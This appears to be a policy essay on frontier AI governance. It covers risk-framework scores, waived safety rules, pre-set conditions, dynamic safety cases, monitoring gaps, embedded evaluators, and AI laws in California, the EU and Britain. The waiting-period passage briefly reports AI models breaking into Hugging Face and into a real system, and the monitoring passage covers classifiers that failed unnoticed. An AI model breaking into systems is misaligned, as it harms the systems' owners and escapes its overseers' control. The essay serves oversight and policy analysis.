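The median score is 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, so most of them could improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use. Governance has the most room for improvement, with a median of 20% and a score of 75% for a company that matched the best. Companies can borrow risk committees and internal audits from banks, but there is no settled method for estimating the risk from a frontier model.

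The scores measure what companies have written, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly, and one with dangerously high thresholds could score well. SaferAI also helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, partly because it also counts published research and model cards. The scores for Anthropic apply to version 2.2 of its policy, from before the company dropped the pause.

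The most worrying result for graded claims is that every company scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, in terms that outsiders can verify. If a company says only that it will avoid "severe" or "unacceptable" risk, nobody outside can show that a model has exceeded its limit.

### How all-or-nothing rules give way

Supporters of grades can reply that strict rules become formalities too, because people waive them. In July 1985, after finding damage to the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, NASA imposed a launch constraint, which barred the shuttle from flying until engineers resolved the problem or a manager formally waived the constraint. The booster project's manager waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved Challenger's last launch in January 1986 did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Anthropic's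 pause commitment also lasted only about two and a half years, though the company announced the change.

A strict rule is most burdensome when it applies, so that is when a company is under the most pressure to waive it. A graded rule requires a smaller sacrifice, such as limiting a model to approved customers for a month, so a company is more likely to comply. But a waiver is a single event that an investigator can find afterwards, while a team can relax a series of grades without any one decision looking important. This difference would mostly disappear if companies had to publish every waiver and every relaxed grade with the reasons.

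### Conditions set in advance and permissions that expire

A developer who chooses the evidence after seeing the results can usually find something favourable. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing each of five independent tests. If the developer may cite any test the model passes, the chance of a favourable result is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the developer must name one test beforehand, the chance is 20%. Setting the conditions for the next stage in advance therefore makes it harder to pick evidence to fit a conclusion, and makes any later change to the scale visible.

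The regulator should also decide beforehand what happens if a test stops being informative, for example because every new model gets full marks. The cautious choice is to treat the condition as unmet until the regulator accepts a better test. Conditions set in advance do little about a danger that everyone underestimated, since nobody will have written a condition for it.

Permissions that expire give companies a reason to complete follow-up studies on time. If a drug maker's permission has no end date, it can keep selling while its study runs late. Europe's conditional authorisations for drugs end on a fixed date, so a company loses money by being late. Renewal can become routine, though, and an expiry date is useless for model weights that have already been published.

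A waiting period, such as Anthropic's 14 days, is a weaker version of the same idea. Parekh reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. OpenAI took a week to learn that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so a two-week wait could have been long enough for it to discover that incident. But Anthropic learned only in August 2026 that one of its models had broken into a real system in January. A 90-day wait would have ended months too early, unless the company had searched its records sooner.

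### Safety cases that monitoring can reopen

A dynamic safety case ties its claims to measurements that staff keep taking after release. Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed this for AI in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024) and worked through an example about cyberattacks. Suppose a developer claims that it detects new kinds of attack within a day. It sets a limit in advance and records how long each detection takes. If one attack goes undetected for a week, the developer has to reopen the claim and every claim that depends on it, and it does not widen access until it has repaired the argument.

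Companies have adopted parts of this. When OpenAI accepts a risk under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. Google DeepMind, by contrast, promised in the second version of its framework to update safety cases through further testing and new threat models, but made updates optional in the third, to be done only "if deemed necessary".

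The 737 MAX crashes show why a warning needs a predetermined consequence. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS, a piece of flight-control software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and the second crash followed within months. If the FAA had decided beforehand what estimate would ground the fleet, it would have found it much harder to justify waiting.

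Monitoring can also fail unnoticed. During the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, a low number of alerts would have looked like good news. A developer can check for this by sending its own forbidden requests at random times. If they get through, the developer knows the monitoring is broken, even if no real user has tried such a request.

### Adversarial reviewers and embedded evaluators

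A reviewer who has to argue that the model is unsafe does what Leveson recommends. The dissenting reports that OpenAI requires before training runs are an example of such a review. But the Nimrod's independent adviser made little difference because the adviser did not do the work. A regulator could make it easier to spot reviewers who don't do the work by requiring them to list their objections, the developer's answers, and which objections remain unresolved.

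Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Amodei proposed them for the whole industry in September 2026, and in November wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators and that a White House accord recommended similar steps. Embedded evaluators can notice a problem before anyone decides what to put in a safety case, and can question a low rating while engineers can still change the design. Someone in that position at BAE could have seen how many of the Nimrod's hazards were still open.

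Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. Evaluators invited by a company have an obvious reason to stay on good terms with it. The FAA's arrangement with Boeing was more extreme because it let some Boeing employees approve work on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 survey, 39% of respondents reported possible undue pressure.

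Evaluators also need to be able to publish. According to Stelling and colleagues, none of the twelve companies promised in its framework to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. In the British Parliament, the MP Liam Byrne asked the prime minister about Anthropic's redaction of much of an evaluator's evidence (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Removing details that would help competitors or attackers is reasonable, but a regulator would need to see what was redacted to judge whether the redactions were too broad.

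### Legal duties in California, Europe and Britain

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that also covers internal use. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it cannot legally change a threshold without disclosing it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management and gives officials powers to check their claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

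The law's main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue. A company can also avoid fines by promising little, because commitments worded as "we may" are hard to violate. Stelling and colleagues add that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

Companies have also separated their legal compliance documents from their own policies. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations and keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, which may go further. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025. A company that broke its voluntary policy would therefore not necessarily break the law. But OpenAI's legal document is broader in one respect, because it covers incidents with more than 50 deaths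 or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies more of the content. Companies that sign it must define the risk they will accept, record what would undermine their justification for a model, and update their report to the EU's AI Office if they have reason to think this has happened. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying duties in the AI Act are binding, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. A company with $10 billion in turnover could be fined $300 million, enough to affect a decision about a launch. Companies still choose the level of risk they accept, although the AI Office can challenge it.

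Britain has no comparable law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by a committee of MPs published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements. Among them are the lack of:

- official definitions of acceptable risk;
- a legal right for government testers to examine models;
- independent verification of companies' safety claims;
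- adequate controls on internal use and training;
- mandatory incident reports;
- a power to restrict or halt deployment;
- stronger safeguards before irreversible releases.

The MPs point out that Britain's AI Security Institute depends on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee action when the institute and a company reach different assessments. They want a strategy that combines specific rules with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

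If the government defined acceptable risk, a company could no longer adjust the definition before a launch. If the government could also halt deployment, a poor grade would have a definite consequence. Ministers can relax a threshold under pressure too, but they would have to answer to Parliament. The proposals are not yet law. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, endorsed human control of AI, rapid incident reporting and independent verification, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", but presented these principles as the start of an international conversation.

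A British law would also have limited reach, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. Britain could keep a model off its market but could not easily stop a developer in California from letting its own staff use it.
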